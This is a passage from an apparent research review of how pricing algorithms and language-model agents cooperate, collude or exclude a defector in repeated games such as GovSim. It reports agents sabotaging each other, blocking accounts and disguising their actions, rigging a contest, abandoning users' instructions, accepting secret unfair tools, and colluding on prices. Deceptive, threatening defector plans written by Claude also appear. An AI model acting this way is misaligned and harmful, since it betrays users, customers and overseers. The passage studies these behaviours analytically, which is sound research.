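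| Sellers | Ratings per program | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% |
| 3 | about 50,000 | 64% |
| 4 | over 750,000 | 56% |

With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three sellers reached a profit gain of about 75%, but all three were learning to keep prices high together. A and B have much less to gain when C always charges the competitive price. Under Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, A and B could together raise their profits by at most about 9%, which is a profit gain of only 8%. C's profit would rise by 39%. A and B could sustain this at a δ of about 0.45, well below the 0.95 used in the experiments, but learners might easily miss such a small reward.

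Calvano and colleagues also tested an "outsider", a seller that entered and left the market at random and stayed for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The outsider made the market less predictable but was not committed to cutting prices. Adding it hindered cooperation more than any other change they tried. The average profit gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and both programs' strategies were best replies to each other in fewer than 10% of sessions.

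Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, analyse what happens if one seller stops cooperating. In their model, the cheapest seller gets every customer, prices range from 0 to 1, and all sellers begin in some equilibrium of the repeated game. One seller whose profit is at or below the median then switches to a *no-regret* strategy, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best fixed price would have. This makes the seller an exploiting agent rather than a constant defector.

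If one of N sellers switches strategy and the others can't adapt to it, the average market price provably cannot exceed approximately (ln N + 1)/N. For three sellers this limit is 0.70, which rules out the highest prices, but prices may still be well above the competitive level of 0. If the other sellers know who has switched and can adapt, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. A and B need similar information to keep cooperating when C doesn't.

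In this model, a pair that charges slightly more than C sells nothing, so it cannot use the partial restraint that Fader and Hauser described. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise finds that, among sellers run by language models, a single participant can determine the price level or its stability.

### Would realistic training produce the same result?

High prices alone do not show that sellers have learned to cooperate. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that recent work distinguishes high prices from collusion, in which several firms' behaviour together keeps prices high. Some algorithms may charge high prices because they have not learned that a lower price would earn more.

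In the trace at the start of this section, a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.6 would have meant that A's experiment raised its rating of withholding only from 1.00 to 1.07. Both agents would have kept contributing, and A would have needed about seven such experiments before it switched to withholding. If A also updated its rating of the move it had not made, using what that move would have earned, its rating of withholding would eventually be 0.33 higher than its rating of contributing, and cooperation would end. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) likewise reports simulations and a proof by other researchers in which Q-learners without memory can keep prices high when they update one rating at a time, but not when they update all of them together. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also concludes that its simulated firms never learn the value of undercutting their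 rivals.

Real sellers don't all change prices at the same moment, which makes accidental coordination less likely. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that high prices among memoryless algorithms are very sensitive to differences in timing. Cooperation based on rewards and punishments is much more robust if each algorithm responds to its rival's current price, but not if it responds to the rival's average price since its own last change. A and B would also do better to observe each other's current load on the cluster than an average.

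Collusion also depends on training conditions. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cites experiments in which sellers that kept exploring enough did not collude, and others in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from training to the market. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to nearly its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that a real firm could go bankrupt from its losses while its algorithm experimented.

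Slow learning is another difficulty. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, or nearly a century if prices change every hour, although they began to raise prices much earlier. Yet *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors that found signs of coordination within a couple of years. Margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had.

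Frick tested whether a newer learning method could close this gap. The method updates its estimates for many similar prices at once and explores more where it is less certain. Two sellers using it could settle on high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly changes. But their average profit gain was only about 30%, less than the 40% they would get by choosing prices at random. Price cuts were unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests, compared with more than 95% in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. Cuts had been unprofitable in 41% of tests after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, so this measure alone cannot show that the sellers learned to punish. Prices did tend to be higher where cuts were unprofitable, but so far the faster method has not produced punishments as reliable as those of the slower one.

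## Language-model agents managing a commons with an uncooperative member

A language-model agent is a large language model with a role, a memory and a set of actions it can choose from each round. Unlike the learners in the previous section, it can read the rules, so a capable model can work out before its first move that heavy fishing will empty a lake. Experiments with these agents therefore test whether a model does this calculation, and whether it recalculates when another agent takes more than its share.

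### The GovSim fishing game

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation that later studies have reused and extended. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch, and all the catches happen at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish at random, ton by ton.
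2. The mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

A run lasts up to 12 months, but the rules the agents read don't specify a final month. Starting from a full lake, five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons each over 12 months. If each asks for 20 tons or more in the first month, they empty the lake and get only 20 tons each.

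Piatti and colleagues ran the same game with two other stories, about shepherds sharing a pasture and factories sharing a river. They ran each story five times per model. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Only two other models succeeded in any run, and many emptied the lake in the first month.

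The story affected the outcome, although the arithmetic was the same. GPT-4-turbo preserved the fishery in all five runs and the pasture in none. These failures happened even though all the agents could have earned far more by holding back.

### A greedy newcomer

In another test, four agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer had instructions to make money, not to care whether any fish remained, and to break rules if that helped. With GPT-4o, the resource lasted the full 12 months in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the average catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8.

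The fishery survived in all five runs with the newcomer, as it had without. The pasture survived in none, down from one, and judging by the overall total, the river also survived in none, down from two. The lower survival rate therefore comes from only three runs.

The fishery may have survived because the original agents were cautious. Without a newcomer, GPT-4o's agents each caught about 5.9 tons a month, although 10 was sustainable. With four such agents, a fifth could take 26 tons a month without shrinking a full lake. The average catch in the fishery fits this explanation. It was 81.0 tons with the newcomer, though it varied widely, and 71.4 in GPT-4o's ordinary runs. Piatti and colleagues compare the 81.0 tons with 108.8, but that figure is for GPT-4-turbo.

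Persuasion may have helped too. In a successful run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer made a very large catch in its first month and smaller ones after discussions with the others, so it was exploitative but responsive to the group. The test also changed the original agents' instructions to include a sentence telling them to care about their village and its people, which may explain some of their restraint.

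### Six ways to defect

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used GovSim to study more elaborate kinds of defection. They made one agent in each group uncooperative and gave it one of six behaviours:

- *Greedy exploitation.* It takes more than its fair share.
- *Strategic deception.* It makes promises that it does not intend to keep.
- *Threat.* It demands a large share and threatens to empty the lake if anyone objects.
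- *Punishment.* It harms agents that break a rule or compete with it, even at a cost to itself.
- *First-mover advantage.* It takes a large amount early, so that the others have to accept what is left.
- *Panic buying.* It overfishes because it fears that others will do so first.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned the uncooperative agent's defection. Before each game, it wrote five plans, each with a message and a catch for every round, and rejected any that broke the rules or did not fit the intended behaviour. It scored the rest for payoff, persuasiveness, difficulty of detection and fit with that behaviour. The agent followed the best plan, which Claude revised after each round. Human judges recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 sample games.

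The planning made the defector much more harmful. Kulshreshtha and colleagues combined survival, catches, equality and overuse into a score from 0 to 100. The group scored about 51 when Claude wrote a single plan without checking or revising it, but only about 16 with the full procedure.

The table shows averages without and with an uncooperative agent. Overuse is the share of catches that exceeded the sustainable level.

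| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Rounds survived | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% → 20% | 12.0 → 6.0 | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% → 0% | 12.0 → 5.2 | 0% → 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 80% → 0% | 10.0 → 3.5 | 8% → 63% |
| Mistral-Large | 33% → 20% | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24% → 31% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% → 0% | 8.0 → 2.0 | 34% → 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% → 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 43% → 80% |

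Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that groups without a defector stayed stable for 12 rounds with no overuse, while groups with one collapsed within one to seven rounds, with 17% to 80% overuse. But only the two GPT models were perfectly stable without a defector. Mistral-7B emptied the lake in the first round with or without one, so its runs don't show how a cooperative group responds to defection.

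Of these behaviours, greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage destroyed the resource fastest, while deception took longer. Groups with a punishing agent lasted longest, because that agent overfished only after another agent had broken its rule.

### Could the others have saved the lake?

In the example plans for the greedy and the threatening agent, the defector takes 25 tons a round. A full lake regrows by 50 tons, which leaves 25 for the others. The next table shows what happens if each of the others takes the same amount every round. It covers two group sizes because Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe groups of four, but their figures fit groups of five. For example, their agents average 20 tons when the lake collapses in the first round, whereas four agents would average 25.

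| Catch by each other agent | Result, group of four | Total catch each | Result, group of five | Total catch each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Lake lasts | 72 | Lake lasts | 72 |
| 8 | Lake lasts | 96 | Collapse in round 3 | 24 |
| 10 | Collapse in round 4 | About 37 | Collapse in round 3 | 22 |
| 25 | Collapse in round 1 | 25 | Collapse in round 1 | 20 |

The other agents could therefore have profited by forming a coalition despite such an agent. In a group of four, the other three could have earned almost four times as much by taking 8 tons each per round as by matching the defector. They would have had to accept catching 96 tons each while the defector caught 300. Agents that refuse to be outscored, like the defensible strategies described earlier, would have lost most of this gain.

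Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not report the other agents' catches separately, so their results do not show directly whether those agents cut back. When the lake collapsed while one agent was taking 25 tons, the others had evidently not cut back enough. The overuse figures also give indirect evidence, although they include the defector's own catches. Overuse was 17% for GPT-5-mini, which the defector could have caused alone. It was 80% for Mistral-7B, so most of the other agents' catches must have been too large as well.

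The games with a greedy agent suggest that some of the other agents increased their catches. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested each behaviour on GPT-4.1-mini, whose agents took about 10 tons each without a defector. Had they kept to that amount, a greedy agent taking 25 tons would have needed three or four rounds to empty the lake. The games ended sooner, so either the others caught more or the greedy agent took more than the 25 tons in the example plan.

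Some agents may also have lowered their catches after a warning, though the evidence is weak. In its example plan, the punishing agent warns that it will take 40 tons every round if anyone takes more than 8. Agents that kept taking 10 would have triggered this at once, yet groups with a punishing agent lasted longest.

The others could not exclude the defector, because GovSim lets agents only talk and fish. Their coalition would also have been fragile. Suppose three agents each take 8 tons a round while a fourth takes 25, and then one of the three also takes 25 for a single round. The stock falls to 68 tons, and the three must stop fishing for two rounds to refill the lake. Over the three rounds, the agent that lapsed catches 25 tons instead of 24, while each of its partners catches only 8. The partners therefore need a way to make lapses unprofitable, as in the theory of repeated games.

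### Long memories and a game without a pair

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how cooperation depends on the number of past rounds an agent can see. Seven models played four games, including a three-player public goods game. Each game had a 99% chance of continuing after every round, up to a limit of 500 rounds. All players in a game ran on the same model.

The table shows how often the agents contributed in the public goods game.

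| Model | Seeing 2 past rounds | Seeing 80 past rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 5.2% |

Across all four games, longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Theory would suggest the opposite, because Murase and Baek's strategies need a longer memory to tell a correction from an attack. The language models seem to have used their memory differently. As their histories grew, their written reasoning mentioned cooperation less often but mentioned risk and betrayal about as often as before. Liu and colleagues suggest that a few defections lead to retaliation, which fills the record and makes more defection seem reasonable.

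The multiplier in this game was 1.5, at which two agents gain nothing by contributing if the third withholds. An agent that stopped contributing because one of the others always withheld would not be making a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether language models would form a coalition against a constant defector.

However, each of the three agents would earn 1.5 if they all contributed. Sustaining this requires a discount factor of only 0.5, and the 99% chance of another round is far above that. GPT-OSS-120B's agents withheld in 96% of rounds, so they missed an outcome that was better for all of them.

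The fact that a pair gains nothing by contributing also matters in a test where Liu and colleagues mixed agents with different memories. One GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw two rounds of history played with two that saw 80, and it contributed 33 percentage points more often than they did. Liu and colleagues call this resilience, but an agent that contributes alone earns only 0.5, half what it would get by withholding. Two short-memory agents playing with one long-memory agent would have been a good test of an implicit coalition if the multiplier had been 2, because the pair could then have gained by contributing.

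### Does reasoning make agents free-ride?

Memory may harm cooperation more when a model reasons step by step before it acts. Liu and colleagues also tested the trust game, which has two players. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it saw 80 past rounds and gave only its decision, but in just 7% of rounds when it had to write out its reasoning first.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models built for reasoning become free-riders in public goods games. But the effect of reasoning varies by model. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, with 80 rounds visible, Mistral-7B's contributions fell from 100% to 50% when it wrote out its reasoning, while Gemma-3-12B's rose from zero to 53%.

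An agent can free-ride because it reasons correctly about a single round but ignores later rounds. Llama-3.3-70B evidently avoided this in the public goods game, where it wrote out its reasoning and still contributed in every round. Yet in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' fishing game, groups running on the same model preserved the lake in only a fifth of runs, even without a defector. The public goods game spells out the payoffs and offers only two moves, while the fishing game requires a calculation about future fish stocks. The model may have been willing to cooperate in both games but unable to work out how much to take from the lake.

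Piatti and colleagues' tests support this explanation. When they asked models to choose a sustainable catch outside the group game, none did so more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on such questions also sustained their resources longer. Some questions assumed equal catches, while others asked models to estimate what the other agents would take, which is closer to the calculation a coalition needs when one member overfishes.

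### Groups of up to 256 agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play for them, much as the entrants did in Fader and Hauser's tournaments. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into code. Half of the prompts were for a "Collective" strategy that served the group, and half were for a "Selfish" one. The programs received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

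The agents played three games of 20 rounds each. The public goods game had a multiplier of 2. In the collective-risk game, each player could spend 1 to help prevent a disaster, and everyone received 2 if at least half contributed. In the commons game, players took either a small or a large share of a regrowing stock.

The next table shows what each cooperator earns in a group of four if the same players cooperate throughout and the rest never do.

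| Game | Nobody cooperates | Two cooperate | Three cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, per round | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Collective risk, per round | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Commons, over 20 rounds | 4 | About 6.2 | About 23 |

A pair gains nothing in the public goods game but doubles its earnings in the collective-risk game, where neither member can leave without causing the disaster. In the commons, a pair gains a little because its restraint delays the collapse of the stock. Three players can prevent the collapse. Larger groups need proportionally larger coalitions. Among 64 players, at least 33 must contribute for contributors to gain in the public goods game, and at least 43 must hold back for the stock in the commons to last.

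The programs did not match these thresholds well. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical Collective strategy was closest to contributing only if all three others had contributed in the previous round. Three players following that rule beside a constant defector would stop contributing after one round and then earn 1 each per round, although continuing would earn them 1.5. The typical strategies from Claude and GPT were closer to contributing if at least one other player had. Three players following this rule would keep contributing together, but two would also keep contributing when they gained nothing from it.

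In the collective-risk game, the Collective strategies instead erred by often contributing when enough others were already doing so. GPT's Collective strategies cooperated in 91% of the situations that Willis and colleagues tested. A contribution beyond the threshold lowers the contributor's payoff by 1 and benefits nobody, so groups did best when only about half of their members had Collective strategies.

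Willis and colleagues then simulated users who tend to copy the model and attitude of higher-earning users. The table shows the results after the population settled. Welfare is the players' total payoff, scaled from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
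| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Coalitions could have gained in all of these games, including the large ones. But in any group, a defector earns more than a cooperator, and users copied whoever earned more. This is less of a problem in small groups, because some contain only cooperators by chance and do very well. Since the simulation only shows which behaviour spreads through imitation, it doesn't show whether a coalition would be worthwhile for members who ignored the defectors' higher earnings.

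### Where a coalition was possible

The same check applies to other common-pool games. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) describes one version in which ten players share a pool of 100 tokens and can each withdraw up to 10. The remaining tokens are tripled and split equally among all ten players. If everyone withdraws 10, each earns 10. If three players withdraw nothing while the rest withdraw 10, those three earn only 9 each, but if four withdraw nothing, they earn 12 each. Two agents that recognised each other in this game would therefore be right not to cooperate if no one else did.

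*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) includes a similar check for a shared energy supply. It calculates whether a planner choosing for all the agents could have sustained their use, and describes their overuse as a self-defeating coordination failure. Such a calculation can show that the group as a whole missed a better outcome, but not whether some agents could have gained while another kept overusing the supply, because the planner also controls that agent.

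The following table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Agents | Who could gain by holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, GovSim with a newcomer | 5 | The other four, unless the newcomer takes more than about 43 tons a month | Fishery survived in all runs; pasture and river in none |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues, GovSim with a defector | 4 | The other three, if the defector takes 25 tons | Most runs collapsed |
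| Liu and colleagues, public goods | 3 | Only all three together | Longer memory greatly reduced cooperation for five of seven models |
| Willis and colleagues, public goods | 4 to 256 | More than half the group | Good results in some small groups, poor ones in large groups under imitation |
| Willis and colleagues, collective risk | 4 to 256 | Half the group | Too many contributors in mostly Collective groups |

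Only the two GovSim experiments put an agent with uncooperative instructions among ordinary agents in a game where the others could profit from restraint. Their results differed, but they also used very different defectors. Piatti and colleagues' newcomer could be persuaded to catch less, while Kulshreshtha and colleagues' agents followed plans that Claude had selected partly for their payoff and persuasiveness.

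### Communication and better instructions

When Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion from GovSim for the four most successful models, the agents overused the resource by 22% more. Most discussions had produced a limit at or below the sustainable level. The agents could not enforce these limits, but once everyone has heard a limit, agents no longer have to guess what the others will do. However, cooperation that depends on such an agreement is not an implicit coalition.

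The test without discussion did not include a greedy newcomer. In games with a defector, such as Kulshreshtha and colleagues', the agents could talk, but their resources usually still collapsed. Talking also lets a defector make promises or threats. A pair that can see every catch may do better to judge an agent by its catches than by what it says.

Another remedy is to have agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Resources lasted four months longer on average. In the fishery, groups running on Claude 3 Haiku went from failing in every run to succeeding in every run.

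The sentence gives agents the sustainable amount as well as the moral idea, so it is hard to tell which helped. It could also mislead them when one agent defects, because it assumes everyone takes the same amount. Five agents can sustainably take 10 tons each from a full lake, but if one takes 25, the other four can take only 6 each. If they still take 10 each, the lake collapses in the third round. A better instruction would tell them to subtract the defector's likely catch from the sustainable total and divide the rest.

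### Sanctions

Sanctions let members punish a defector without giving up the coalition. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents start each round with 20 tokens and choose whether to join a group that allows sanctions. Each punishment token takes 3 tokens from its target. A free-rider can save at most 20 tokens by not contributing, so seven punishment tokens from the other members would take 21 and leave it worse off than if it had contributed, though each member would prefer that the others spend those tokens.

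The game in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* also has an eight-player version with sanctions. A player who withdraws 10 tokens instead of none gains 6.25 at the expense of the rest. Each sanction takes 1 token from the sender and 2 from the target, so four sanctions are needed to make the withdrawal unprofitable. Three players who withdraw nothing gain only 3.75 tokens in total from doing so, less than the 4 tokens they would spend on those sanctions. They should therefore punish a player only if this is likely to change its behaviour. If the player stops withdrawing, each of the three earns another 3.75 tokens in every later round.

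Language models may not punish the right agent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in an earlier experiment. When punishment was available, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, while the language-model agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to punish the agents that contributed most, even at the start, when no one had a history to punish. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no real difference.

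If A and B behaved like this, they would fine each other and leave C alone. The models were small, so more capable ones might choose their targets better. But a coalition can use sanctions effectively only if its members first agree on who the defector is.

### Changing how an agent remembers and reasons

Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With 80 past rounds visible, its contributions in the public goods game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also increased in the three games not used in training. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

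In another test, the researchers replaced all but the last two of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the lost cooperation in the two-player trust game. The history was just as long, so its content, rather than its length, had caused the loss.

Neither test included a constant defector, and both remedies could make things worse if one were present. A and B may keep trying to bring C back into the group if they forget that it always withholds. If they learn to contribute whatever happens, C can exploit them, and in this game they would gain nothing when only the two of them contribute. A more selective memory would keep a summary of how each agent usually behaves and discard records of old retaliation between A and B. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting and summaries for future work.

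### Contracts, mediators and exclusion

The GovSim experiments did not test binding contracts or a mediator that could act for the agents. The mayor only reports catches and runs the discussion. Contracts helped the reinforcement learners in Hughes and colleagues' games, where two learners with contracts left a third with no share of the prize. In a fishing game where a defector takes 25 tons, a contract binding three other agents to 8 tons each would prevent the lapse described above. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, a contract between two agents would achieve nothing.

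Excluding the defector would help the other three agents even more on the lake. Each could take 16 tons a round instead of 8, and one member's lapse would no longer force the others to stop fishing for two rounds.

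## Language-model agents that misjudge or exclude a third agent

Retaliating against an agent or excluding it makes sense only if that agent is the problem, and language-model agents can badly misjudge whether it is. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each copy worked from its own computer, and the program was on a fourth computer that all three could change. At first, none knew about the others.

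As the agents replaced each other's versions, each found its own work undone. Another agent could have wanted to stop it, or could only have had a different instruction. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others' by shutting down their programs, blocking their accounts and disguising what they were doing. Each retaliation then gave the others real evidence of hostility. Three tit-for-tat players can start retaliating over a similar misunderstanding when A withholds to punish C and B takes this for an attack.

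In this report's terms, each agent mistook a rival with a conflicting goal for a malicious agent. Such a rival gains nothing from the damage itself, so it may accept a deal that a malicious agent would refuse.

### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic watched each group for four hours, ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the endings into four groups:

- *Force.* An agent locks the others out, for example by removing their access to the shared computer.
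- *Passivity.* All but one of the agents give up.
- *Truce.* All three agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- *Not settled.* The conflict is still going on at the end.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

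The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first locked the others out, and the agents reached a truce only after it reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action more quickly. All three agents were also copies of one model, which may make a truce easier to reach than between different models.

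Truces became possible when the agents told each other their goals and recognised that their instructions conflicted. In many of these episodes, they left apologies in the shared project, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. Anthropic suspects that to reach a truce, agents must consider how others will see and react to their moves, and be willing to stop when instructions are ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating.

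In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to choose a language, comparing how well the program performed in each. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two accepted the result. The contest ended the conflict, but those two agents had abandoned their users' instructions to follow a rule that no user had approved.

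### Why no pair sided against the third

Anthropic describes settlements among all three agents and victories by one, but no alliance of two against the third. The outcome counts alone cannot rule out such an alliance, because an episode in which two agents locked out the third might be classified as force.

Two agents that shut out the third would have had little to share, because only one language could win and they would still have had to fight each other. They could have agreed to a contest between themselves, which would have raised each one's chance of winning from a third to a half if all three were evenly matched. But that would have required trust in the middle of a conflict, and a three-way truce was available that also stopped the damage. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how agents misread each other than about whether they form coalitions.

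### Deciding which agent to distrust

Two other experiments in Anthropic's report concern how well agents judge each other's information. In the first, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar once two other scouts contradicted it. With only two scouts, the agent could not have told which one was wrong when they disagreed.

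As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

In the second experiment, agents did worse if they made the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact favouring the right one was known to only one agent. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time.

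The results show that any pair of agents trying to exclude a third can err in two ways. If A and B trust C too easily, C can deceive them, but if they distrust whoever disagrees with them, they may exclude the one agent that is right. Making agents more suspicious would make the first error less likely and the second more likely.

### When all the agents act alike

Copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. Anthropic tested this with agents that managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth, a problem much like the processor cluster. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

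Similar agents can also cooperate at the expense of others. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a Bertrand game. In the textbook version, sellers of the same product each set a price, and customers buy from the cheapest. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

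The public board helps because every seller can see a price cut and respond to it. In the textbook game, N sellers that charge the same price each get 1/N of the total profit. A seller that undercuts the rest by a penny takes almost all the profit for one round. If the others respond by selling at cost from then on, high prices can last only if the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight.

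As with the pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error, all the sellers cooperate, which harms customers. This result doesn't show that two sellers would keep their prices high if a third refused to. In the textbook game, as in Collina and colleagues' model, those two would sell nothing.

### Secret tools that favour a pair

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether an agent would accept an advantage that it could share with only one other player. Agents played two games in groups of four. In *Liar's Bar*, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge faces a growing risk of elimination. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples that stop growing if the shared river becomes too polluted. They can spend time cleaning the river or freeze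 a neighbour for five steps.

The researchers offered an agent either a private channel to a partner or secret strategic hints for both partners. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The next table shows the results for the four models that the researchers accessed through their providers' interfaces.

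| Model | Accepted the channel | Formed an alliance | Accepted the hints | Formed an alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 formed few alliances because they usually invited Claude, which turned them down. Gemini usually invited GPT-4.1 to share the hints, and GPT-4.1 agreed. An agent that refuses alliances can therefore protect outsiders, but only if the agent looking for an ally invites it.

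Some agents may have accepted because their instructions were to maximise survival and points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed this goal, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. All eight open-weight models behaved as before.

The refusals depended on the offer's wording. When the offer did not mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused two tools that the offer described as fair and open to every player, so its refusals are not clear evidence that it objected to unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B accepted both fair tools every time.

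Zeng and Rudzicz always treat refusal as the right response. This is reasonable when the agent is told that the tool harms others, but a private channel can have harmless uses, so an agent that accepts a neutrally described one may not intend harm. The stronger finding is that agents accepted openly unfair offers.

The researchers used four small open-weight models to see what pairs did with the tools. Allied agents coordinated against the others, which produced lasting gaps in scores. In *Liar's Bar*, the hints told partners to challenge the other players and not each other, so those games partly measured whether agents follow advice. Partners given the channel had to devise a plan themselves.

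### Coalitions inside cooperative teams

The players in those games were rivals from the start. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined teams whose members all had the same goal, such as scheduling meetings or assigning software tasks. In some teams, two members had a secret channel. Some of these pairs were told to maximise their own combined reward, while others received no instruction beyond the team's goal. The researchers compared both groups with teams that had only a public channel.

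To measure who benefited, the researchers calculated each agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the pair's. A second language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed when the pair had a secret channel.

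| Change from teams without a secret channel | Pair with an instruction to collude | Pair without one |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 15 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 15 of 19 | 2 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the second column as unprompted collusion, but the count alone is weak evidence for it. If the secret channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about 32% of the time, and 15 or more would rise about 1% of the time.

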